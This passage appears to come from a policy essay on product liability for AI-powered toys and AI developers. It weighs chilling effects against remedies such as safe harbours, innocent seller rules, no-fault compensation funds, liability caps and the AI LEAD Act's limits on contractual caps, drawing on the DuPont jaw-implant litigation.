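A concern for start-ups is the fixed cost of compliance and of defending a suit. Mullin (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *California's A.B. 412*, argued that a bill on AI training data would crush start-ups and strengthen the largest companies. The bill would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. It did not address injuries, but in either case a large company can spread its legal costs over more customers. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, opponents of the AI LEAD Act say that unclear liability could deter start-ups. Goldman's fear that model makers will keep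 their models to themselves is a related concern.

Small resellers face the same problem as the shop, and insurance exclusions for AI make it worse. An exclusion applies however careful a shop is, so a shop that can't find other cover may stop selling AI toys even though no one has judged them unsafe. Independent reviewers have less to fear because the law mostly protects their honest opinions. But people's fear doesn't always match their legal risk, as licensed professionals' withdrawal from online investment discussions suggests.

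Actual withdrawals are hard to classify as chilling effects. Some of the toys that Amazon removed after PIRG's tests may have been safe. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took a harmless pastime from some teenagers and may have protected others. CivitAI blocked all users in the United Kingdom in July 2025, blaming the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act. This was a clearer loss of lawful activity, but CivitAI was responding to regulatory duties, not claims for damages. None of these examples is nearly as good a measurement of chilling effects as the 36% fall in implant patents.

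### Rules that might limit the damage

Lawmakers can make liability depend on control. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 did this by protecting suppliers that took no part in making the implant. The AI LEAD Act would do much the same for deployers that neither modify nor misuse a system. Like the component rule, such laws have the weakness of rewarding suppliers for staying out of safety work.

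Another option is to require knowledge, as the FTC does for tools with honest uses and as it insisted in the Rytr case, partly to avoid burdening innovation. But FOSTA also required knowledge or intent, and Craigslist still closed its personals section. The two sides argue about knowledge during a lawsuit, after the costs have begun, and a platform that receives many complaints can't be sure a jury will believe it didn't know.

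Innocent seller rules avoid some of that uncertainty. But in Texas and Illinois the protection ends when the manufacturer can't pay, which leaves sellers exposed in the same situation that caused the implant shortage. The jaw implant patients turned to DuPont because Vitek had gone bankrupt.

A *safe harbour* protects anyone who meets stated conditions. A shop might be protected, for example, if it sold only toys that an accredited laboratory had tested in long conversations. The main lesson of the DuPont cases is that the protection has to work early, because DuPont would have saved most of its $40 million if judges had dismissed the suits in the first few months. But a fixed list of tests goes out of date, and firms have little legal reason to do more than it requires.

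Early dismissal also leaves injured people without compensation. Vitek was bankrupt, and a law that released DuPont from the lawsuits sooner would not have covered the jaw patients' medical bills. By contrast, when Congress limited drug companies' liability for childhood vaccines in 1986, it also set up a no-fault scheme to compensate people injured by the vaccines. Somebody would have to pay for a similar fund for AI toys, and a flat levy on every toy would charge careful and careless makers the same.

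Caps are a compromise between full liability and none. Suppose the law limited the developer's liability to ten times the toymaker's annual fee, or $600,000. The developer's expected liability would be $24,000 without the filter and $6,000 with it. A developer with 20 toy customers would save $18,000 per customer by spending $4,500 per customer, so it would build the filter and keep the customers. A developer with only one would keep the customer but skip the filter, which would cost more than it saved. If the toymaker was bankrupt, a family with a $5 million award would collect at most $600,000.

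Firms can also cap liability between themselves by contract, and the AI LEAD Act would restrict these caps. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability under it. That would help a toymaker that had to accept a developer's standard terms. But the polymer suppliers that stayed in the implant market did so with strong indemnities, so the Act's effect would depend largely on what courts considered unreasonable.

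Supporters of liability reply that clear rules help sales. The findings in the bill's text, as published by Congress, state that product liability gives developers and deployers the certainty to keep innovating. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, argues that liability and innovation work together. The economics supports part of this argument. Parents who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one may buy neither, and knowing that the maker has to pay for injuries gives them some reassurance. Hospitals did pay for safer scanners after the radiation scare.

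The 1998 Act gave implant suppliers certainty by reducing their liability, but a clear strict rule could also give shops certainty while increasing theirs. A shop that knew it would owe $1 an owl could add a dollar to the price and keep selling. A shop that fears it will owe $4, and can't find out whether it's right, stops selling.
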